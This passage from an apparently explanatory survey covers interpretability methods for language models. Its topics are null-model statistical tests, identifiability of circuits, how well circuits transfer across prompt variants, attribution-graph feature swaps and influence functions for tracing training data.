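
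The researchers then compared the ordinary, trained BERT with 100 random versions on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one for each layer. The accuracy of these probes is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. It may still have done so, since its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers and a different test might detect it.

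Other results partly held up under the same comparison. When the researchers used probes to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks. They also tested a well-known claim that language models represent where places are. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a probe using only the word embeddings (the numbers the model assigns to words before its first layer) explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. With random layers on top of the embeddings, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over random layers was far too large to be chance. So the layers learned something about geography, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

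### Readable features in random transformers

Attribution graphs depend on features that people can name, so it matters whether such a feature is evidence that the model has learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Like the transcoders used for Haiku, sparse autoencoders express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large collection. The researchers applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of those models with random weights.

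A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The language model then saw passages with some words marked and judged, from the description, whether the marked words activated the feature. These judgments determined the feature's score. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Features from random versions of the smallest models scored lower.

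One control gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. Its features scored close to chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to all features. A random network can apparently produce features that a language model can describe as long as each word keeps the same embedding.

But the features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a handful of words, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something learned, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

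The Dallas case looks more convincing than a collection of readable labels would. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", so a feature that only recognised that word would probably have stayed inactive. A random network also wouldn't have answered "Sacramento" when researchers swapped in the California features.

A tool can also get good scores without finding the features that a trained model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. On trained language models, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. In a test of editing the model's output, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. The researchers also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this experiment, three of the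 four kinds of autoencoder tested explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

### How to test against null models

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights, which researchers analyse by the same method for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general test that works for probes, heatmaps and circuits:

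1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record its score, T.
3. Make B null models, apply the same method to each from the beginning, and record their scores.
4. Count the null models that scored at least T, and call that number k.
5. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The p-value estimates how often a null model would score as well as the trained model did. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the trained model counts as one of the B + 1 systems. If the trained model were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1).

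With 20 null models, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one of the 20 matches the trained model, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 null models, the minimum is 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which requires at least 239 null models.

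The null models must go through the same selection as the trained one. If a researcher shows the best of 50 heatmaps from her trained network, she should compare it with the best of 50 from each random network. She should also report the size of the difference, because a trained model can beat every null model by a trivial amount.

The right null model depends on the claim.

| What the researcher randomises | What she learns if the original scores higher |
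|---|---|
| All the weights | Training added something to the architecture and the input |
| All the layers, but not the word embeddings | The trained layers added something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | What that block learned matters to the result |
| The labels, before training the model | The result depends on the real relation between inputs and labels |
| The labels, only when analysing the model | The link between activity and labels is unlikely to be chance |

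Shuffling the labels only in the analysis would not have revealed the problem with the probe on the random BERT, because the words really are linked to their sentiment. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, makes the same distinction and uses random-weight models to find out what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenization, and fitted readout.

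A network with random weights is of little use for testing a claim about why a model gave a particular answer, since it would not give that answer. For the Dallas prompt, a better comparison would be to inhibit random groups of features, matching the number of features and the strength used in the original intervention, and see how often "Austin" disappears. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which researchers removed chosen components and then ten random sets of the same size. Ten sets give a useful average, but a p-value based on them could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

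Many of these checks need little compute. For example, researchers can randomise one block of a large model or shuffle labels without retraining. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires a model to pass two null tests before anyone uses its method to interpret the model's neurons. Seven further checks only describe the limits of the interpretation, and the whole set must be repeated for every new model.

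### Two explanations that fit the same evidence

Comparing an explanation with a null model can show that it fits better than it would if the model had learned nothing, but not that it is better than a rival explanation of the same trained model. A slightly embellished example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why.

Suppose a tiny network reads a film review and outputs 1 if the review contains the word "excellent" and 0 otherwise. It has two units, A and B, which each switch on when the word is present, and it outputs 1 if either is on. One researcher claims that A produces the output and B contributes nothing. Another claims the reverse.

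The usual test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. With either unit switched off, the other still gives the right output for every review. Both claims therefore pass perfectly on any number of reviews, though they contradict each other. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't decide between them, because each circuit has one unit.

Forcing one unit on when the word is absent separates the claims:

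| | Word absent | Word present | Word absent, A forced on | Word absent, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either is enough" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. In this example, the first two columns aren't enough to identify one, but all four are. A researcher who had only the first two should report that either unit, or both, might be responsible, instead of reporting only the circuit her program found first.

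It may be harder to settle on one explanation of a real network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

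The researchers also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. This test replaces internal values with values from other inputs, which makes it stricter than switching off parts of the network. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The totals overstate the practical disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. But the two algorithms are conflicting accounts of how the network computes XOR. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once tended to have fewer. The researchers acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks and might not have the same problem. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits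 in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

It is easy to confuse a lack of identifiability with other reasons an explanation can be wrong, which need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | With 300 sentences, a direction in BERT correlates with sentiment by luck | More data, and a correction for multiple comparisons |
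| Poor fit | A model multiplies two features, and the explanation can only add up separate contributions | A richer kind of explanation |
| Lack of identifiability | "Only A matters" and "Only B matters" pass the same test | Different interventions, or fewer admissible explanations |
| Measuring something other than the claim | A probe can read sentiment from a network, and someone reports that the network computes it | A suitable null model, or a more modest claim |

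Neither more reviews nor a narrow confidence interval would settle the dispute about A and B, because each researcher could be very sure, and correct, that her circuit reproduces the output.

### Do researchers need all this?

Better methods can help, and some researchers expect them to fix these failures, which they attribute to particular methods. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoders on 3,200 artificial features. When all the features were equally common, one autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only three features. In a more realistic version, the best autoencoder recovered only 43%, and all four explained about the same share of the variation. The researchers could tell which was best only because they had made the features themselves. When the true features are unknown, people need some comparison to tell whether a new method is better or just produces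 more attractive results.

Others hold that a network implements one true algorithm, which careful work will reveal. The film-review example does have a correct answer, which is that either unit is enough, and the right intervention showed that the researchers who said "only A" were wrong. Believing in one true algorithm is therefore a reason to care about identifiability, because nobody can claim to have found that algorithm while others fit the evidence equally well. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

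A more practical view is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer can predict the film-review network's output equally well by watching A or B. But if she wants to stop the network from detecting the word and believes that only A matters, she will switch off A and find that nothing changes. Whether the wrong explanation is good enough depends on how she plans to use it. Claims of usefulness also need a comparison, since a heatmap that helps people find birds may help no more than an edge detector.

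Exploratory work has the best case for skipping these tests, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts it. A researcher who computed a p-value for every attribution graph she looked at might give up on a faint pattern that deserved a closer look. But she needs the tests once she presents one of those graphs as evidence of how the model works.

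## Whether a mechanism found in one case holds in others

An explanation that is right for one prompt can be wrong for another that looks similar. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model's refusal of one request had a different cause from its refusal of a similar request, which they had explained in an earlier publication.

Suppose a researcher has established that a language model used a Texas step when it completed the sentence about Dallas. To claim that the model works this way in general, she has to specify which prompts the claim covers and test some that she hasn't used. She could reword the prompt, for instance by replacing "containing" with "that contains". She could change the template, the sentence pattern that different names fit into, by turning the statement into a question. Or she could change the dataset and use sentences about cities from novels or news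 reports. Each change moves further from the original case, so finding the same mechanism after the later ones supports a broader claim.

A researcher can test whether a mechanism found on one prompt holds on another in two ways. She can explain the model's prediction on the new prompt from scratch and compare the new explanation with the old one, or she can keep the old explanation and intervene on its components to check whether they still produce the answer. The two tests can disagree, and much of the dispute about how well circuits generalise comes from researchers relying on different tests.

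### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's last layer. They ran the model on 164,246 questions from Quora, and the questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a particular song. When they ran the same model on 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences began with a date and reported an event. On about 198,000 sentences from novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt the label "song meanings".

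Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore hardly evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

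Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activity, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activity. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy are German-speaking Alpine villages and those in Japan are fishing villages, but "north" doesn't mean either of these things.

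Some directions may still have a meaning that holds across datasets. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Since one dataset isn't enough to tell which patterns hold in others, the researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several.

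### Why top examples test only half of a label

Labeling a neuron "pets" implies that it is active only when there is a pet, and whenever there is one. Looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly tests only the first claim. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes this point within a mathematical framework that covers the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies.

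One example is a neuron that responds to pets, with a dataset of six pictures showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The last column of the table gives the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Both, divided by either |
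|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A person who looks only at pictures that activate the neuron has only the first column of numbers, where "animal" fits as well as "pet". She has to look at pictures of animals that don't activate the neuron to find out that "animal" is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to score such labels. They made correct labels too narrow in one test and too broad in the other, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the measure in the last column. Scoring a label only on highly activating inputs failed, though they describe this as perhaps the most common method. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

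A better measure might not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, because the "song meanings" explanation might have passed both halves of the test on Quora questions. The researcher also needs data that could show the neuron responding to something else.

Case studies inherit these weaknesses because the feature labels in an attribution graph usually come from passages that activate each feature. Suppose a feature labelled "Texas" in the Dallas graph also responds, a little less strongly, to Oklahoma. The passages that activate it most might all mention Texas. The graph would then be right about Dallas, but a reader who used it to predict what the model does with a prompt about Tulsa would be misled.

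### Carrying a circuit to a new variant of a task

Researchers usually find a circuit using many prompts of one kind rather than a single prompt. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether such circuits still work when the prompts change but the task stays the same.

The researchers used four tasks common in this field. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions Ann and Tom and says that Tom gave a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Ann". In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to say what one box contains. The other two tasks were addition and completing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks that differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, a sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use the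 passive voice.

For each variant, they estimated how much every connection between the model's components contributed to the right answer, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on 200 from another. The score was

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. G is the whole model. C is the model with every connection outside the circuit carrying activity from an altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with all connections doing so. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's preference, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The literature calls this score faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so "recovery" is a clearer name for it here.

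The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a circuit as transferring if its recovery on the other variant fell short of the recovery of that variant's own circuit by no more than the expected noise.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
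| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mostly reflects that one task. Sequence completion always transferred and indirect object identification rarely did, so no single figure measures how well circuits generalise. The test also counted any loss larger than the noise as a failure, however small, but some losses were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a recovery of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

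Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. In Llama, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The model may have one mechanism and use more of it for the longer sum. Rai and colleagues note that two distinct mechanisms with some shared parts could produce the same result. They regard the seven pairs for which transfer failed in both directions as the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

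### A good circuit for two mechanisms

A researcher who put all the variants into one dataset might never notice that the model handles them differently. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks for which Llama clearly uses different mechanisms. The addition circuit had a recovery of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a recovery of 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two had a recovery of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than the separate circuits.

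The mixed circuit mostly combined the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score across a whole dataset can therefore come from one mechanism or several.

To address this, they sort the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a separate circuit for each group. They tried this on the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. For four pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker split. Random groups produced such a split for two pairs. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping, so this method detects only the clearest differences.

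### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each sentence instead of averaging across sentences. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They took 1,000 sentences from several templates, found the connections in GPT-2 small that were important for each sentence, and measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared.

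The templates fell into two separate groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no connections across groups. The circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in unlimited ways. They also warn that using a circuit from one sentence to steer the model on another can have the opposite of the intended effect. In one case, they tried to push the model towards plural verbs and pushed it towards singular verbs instead.

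A limited number of circuits could still handle an unlimited number of templates. If every template for subject–verb agreement fell into one of the two groups, a researcher could describe the whole task with two circuits. The next template might always belong to a third group, but she could estimate how likely this is by drawing new templates from ordinary text and counting how many fit neither group.

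### Circuits that survive a change of prompt

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the same grammatical task in a different model, Pythia-1b, and got a much more encouraging result. Using only sentences like "The key to the cabinet", they built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They then tested it on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, on simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and on 80 examples from Wikipedia.

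Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb on the original template, and 67% to 86% on the new material. Replacing it with activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself on the original template, and 78% to 89% on the new material. The circuit failed on prompts with an adverb added to the end, so even this robust mechanism has limits that tests on the original template didn't reveal.

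The two results on agreement do not strictly contradict each other. Wu and colleagues built new circuits and compared their connections, while Yao and colleagues kept one circuit and checked whether it still controlled the verb. The two groups also studied different models. Someone would have to run both tests on both models to tell whether the results differ because of the methods or the models.

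A mechanism can also change during training. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b was already good at agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and remained good. But the attention head that carried most of the information at the end of training was neither of the two that had carried most of it earlier. An explanation of one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next version, even if both give the same answers.

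Small changes in wording seem to matter less than changes in template. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that language models use to grade text in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The tasks included rating how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and how far one follows from another. They then reworded the instruction, for example by turning a question into a command, and traced the circuits again.

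Two circuits found with the same wording will still differ somewhat, because each comes from a limited sample. Splitting the data into random halves and finding a circuit in each gives a measure of this variation. Averaged over two models and three tasks, the top 100 connections overlapped by about 65% between halves and by about 62% between the original and the reworded instruction. On average, then, rewording changed the circuits about as much as resampling did, but it changed them more in some cases and less in others. For Qwen2.5-7B on sentence similarity, the overlap was 75% between halves and 60% after rewording.

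The comparison also slightly favours rewording, because the original and reworded prompts contained the same sentences to be graded, while the two halves of the data contained different ones. Each half also had fewer sentences, which makes its circuit noisier. Tracing the reworded circuits on half of the data too would make the comparison fairer.

When Feldhus and colleagues also rephrased the question and renamed the prompt's fields, such as using "Input:" in place of "Sentence:", the average overlap fell to about 42%. Most people would think this change as trivial as the first, so it is risky to judge by eye which changes a mechanism should hold under.

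### The best of several circuits for one question

A circuit traced on another version of a question can explain the model's answer to the original better than a circuit traced on the original itself. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the connections behind a single answer. For each question, they build one circuit from the original and one from each of nine other versions, usually paraphrases. They test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that comes closest to reproducing the model's preference among the answers.

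They tried this on multiple-choice exam questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 386,713 connections. The best circuits reached an average score of about 0.6 out of 1 with 1.3% of the connections. Circuits built from the original question alone needed 51.7% to reach the same score.

The researchers selected the circuit by its score on the same question for which they report the score, so this is another case of choosing the best of several attempts. The result supports the claim that a small circuit can reproduce much of the model's behaviour on that question, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that circuit.

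Wu and Barez therefore checked whether the winning circuits had won by chance. For one randomly chosen sentence about two people, they built circuits of 500 connections in GPT-2 small from the sentence, from its stand-ins, and from the average over 1,000 such sentences. All of these circuits shared 66 connections. Two random sets of 500 from the model's 32,491 connections would share about eight, and a larger number of sets would almost certainly share none.

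The common core suggests that the circuits are variations on one mechanism. But the stand-ins for this task were other sentences of the same type, not true paraphrases, so the result is about different examples of the task rather than rewordings of one example. The result also comes from a single sentence, and most of the 500 connections in each circuit were outside the core.

### Different connections, same computation

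Whether two circuits count as the same depends on how a researcher compares them. Suppose that in both circuits information passes from component A to component D, which produces the answer, but in one it goes through B and in the other through C. Together the circuits have five connections (A to B, B to D, A to C, C to D, and D to the output) and share only the last, so their overlap is 20%. They share two of the four components, A and D, so by that measure the overlap is 50%. If B and C do the same job on every prompt, each circuit will also give the right answer on the other's prompts, so by a test of transfer the match is perfect.

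Now suppose that B works only on statements and C only on questions, so neither circuit works on the other's prompts. The overlaps are still 20% and 50%, so we can distinguish these situations by testing transfer but not by measuring overlap.

Real circuits show the same gap between the measures. In Gemma-3-27B, the largest model that Feldhus and colleagues studied, two circuits for judging grammar, each found using half of the data, shared about 34% of their connections but 65% of their components. The researchers suspect that the model has several equivalent routes and that each circuit includes a different selection of them.

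Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a mechanism found in one case holds in others in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which an earlier run reappeared, and the models had to continue the repetition. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. For each model, they drew three samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits.

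The circuits looked specialised when compared by overlap. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% of their connections on average, compared with 37% for two from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models. These results alone might have suggested separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

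The transfer tests, by contrast, suggested that connections found in one band also help in others. The researchers took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to a core shared by all the conditions. The resulting accuracy gain on other bands was 97% of the gain on the original band in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. Circuits from different samples of the same band also worked equally well on each other's data, although in the largest model only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three samples.

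These results are informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these networks, removing components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different parts. The same tests found differences in both connections and transfer, as they should.

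Their conclusion applies best to the change they made. Common and rare words require the same copying rule, but a question about the eighth object in a list may require something that a question about the first doesn't. The circuits also combined all positions in a prompt, so the tests could have missed mechanisms that differ only in where in the prompt they operate.

Transfer also differed by direction. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words were 92% accurate on the more common ones, but circuits from the more common words were 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of what the circuits for more common words used. That explanation doesn't apply to the 86 pairs that transferred one way in the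 earlier experiment, because all the circuits compared there contained the same share of the model's connections.

### Problems with measuring transfer

Transfer is the better test of whether two circuits perform the same function, but the test can easily be too lenient. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search had rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit tested this way may seem to work in every case because it contains much of the model.

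Scores on single prompts can also be misleading because the recovery formula divides by the whole model's change in preference, which is sometimes close to zero. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 21 instead of a perfect 1, although the two outputs barely differ. Wu and colleagues found a sentence on which the distance from a perfect score was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but around 80 for a larger circuit. They argue that such extreme scores usually come from the division and not from a faulty circuit.

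Overlap remains a useful, quick way to find prompts worth testing for transfer, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. Wu and colleagues examined models trained to have few non-zero weights, which some people hoped would make a model use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose, but overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount in one of the two tasks they tested, so the templates may only have been sharing components the model now used for everything.

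Even perfect transfer doesn't prove that two prompts use the same mechanism. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. A convincing case needs a small circuit from each kind of prompt that also works on the other kind, and a control showing that the test can fail.

### From one attribution graph to thousands of swaps

Attribution graphs are harder to generalise than circuits of this kind, because each describes a single prompt and somebody has to label its features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by fixed rules after running each one on four or five related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma-2-2B peaked on the word "is", which suggested that it responded to that word. On the related prompts it also peaked on "the" and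 "as", and in each case the next word was "capital". They therefore labelled it as promoting "capital". Adding a few prompts changed the interpretation of this feature, as changing the dataset did for the BERT neuron.

The researchers then extended the swap that had turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" to all 50 American states, for 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, they suppressed the features labelled for the first state's prompt, amplified those for the second's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. As a control, they repeated this with random features, using the same number in each layer. They also built similar sets of prompts about book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

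| Subject | Pairs | Successful swaps | Successful swaps with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For many prompts, the labels pick out features that matter. Birardi and Paulo also tried amplifying and suppressing the most influential features in each graph, regardless of their labels. This succeeded for only 4.2% of the state pairs, so influence alone does not explain why intervening on the labelled features worked.

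The percentages are high partly because the researchers made several attempts on each pair and counted the best result. They could swap the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, which makes seven versions, and they searched for a better strength when the usual one failed. They also counted the best attempt for the random features, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair. But 72.8% is the share of pairs for which at least one version worked, and a researcher who had to choose one version in advance would succeed less often.

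The swaps also provide less evidence for two-step reasoning than one might expect from their number, because some versions amplify the features for the new capital directly. If a model names Sacramento after its Sacramento features are amplified, this shows that the labels are good, but not that the model normally reaches that answer through California. To learn how often the intermediate step matters, one would count only the swaps that changed the state features alone.

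### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Most of the circuits and graphs described above came from short prompts that followed a fixed pattern. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tool use. The tool-use prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

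For each failure, the researchers looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and for an alternative that would have put it right. Four language models proposed the wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The alternative had to lead to a correct answer when the researchers substituted it. They then attributed the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens,

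score(wrong token) − score(better token),

to the words in the prompt and to the model's internal states. They required a difference of more than 1, which means that the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 41% of failures met these conditions. That left about 200 cases, or about a fifth of the failures Tan and colleagues collected. They conclude that the method gives informative signals for some failures but doesn't apply to all. The conditions make the remaining cases cleaner, but they also exclude failures with no identifiable first mistake and those that no single substitution would repair. Any pattern among the remaining cases therefore describes only mistakes that changing one token can repair.

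## Naming a training example as the source of an output

Suppose a language model writes that a certain lighthouse opened in 1871, and a researcher says it did so because of one page on a local history site. She is making a counterfactual claim that the output would have been different if the page had been absent from the training data, or had counted for more or less during training. To check this directly, she would have to retrain the model without the page. That is too expensive for most models, so researchers usually estimate the effect.

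### What the claim does not mean

A page can support an output without having caused it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped a model, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support the model's output. If a model outputs the date 1871, a page published after training can corroborate the date but can't have contributed to the output.

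Resemblance is also different from influence. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images that made the model less confident about a test image of a 7 were also 7s. Someone who looked only for similar images with the same label would have counted them as support.

Searching for text that resembles the output sometimes finds the right document. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave a small model one extra training step on the passage that each method ranked first, then measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. For Wikipedia-style sentences, the passage from a keyword search changed it by 159% on average, and the passage from their own method by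 134%.

Even a word-for-word match doesn't identify a cause. If the same sentence appears on a thousand pages, the model would probably still have written it if any one of them had been missing. A page can also affect the answer without containing the date. Matlin and colleagues cite research on tracing facts in which some influential examples did not contain the fact, but made the answer more likely through related names or relations. Pages about other lighthouses of the 1870s might have this effect. Calling a page a cause therefore doesn't imply that it was the only source of the fact, or even that it was a source.

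The claim that a training example is the source of an output also depends on which change to the training data the researcher has in mind. Removing a page, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and Matlin and colleagues point out that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify conclusions about another.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into machine learning from robust statistics, where they date from the 1970s. An influence function estimates how the loss on one prediction, a measure of how badly the model does on it, would change if a training example counted for slightly more:

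I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training example, and z_test is the prediction to explain.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows how that loss would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly.
- ∇L(z_test) is the same for the prediction.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to movements that would hurt the model on its other training examples.

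A negative I means that more weight on z would lower the loss, so z helped the prediction. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n and so should change the loss by about −I/n. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident.

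A one-parameter model is enough to try the formula. A shop has four past delivery times of 2, 4, 6 and 12 days, and predicts the same number, θ, for every parcel. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets θ to the average, 6. The next parcel takes 10 days, so the loss on it is ½ × (6 − 10)² = 8.

To estimate the influence of the 12-day delivery, we need its gradient, 6 − 12 = −6, and the new parcel's gradient, 6 − 10 = −4. The Hessian is 1. The influence is −(−4) × 1 × (−6) = −24, so removing the delivery should raise the loss by 24/4 = 6. If we remove it and recompute the average, the average falls to 4 and the loss rises from 8 to 18, an increase of 10. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it assumes a slight change and this delivery is a quarter of the data. With 10,000 deliveries and the same average, the estimate would be almost exact.

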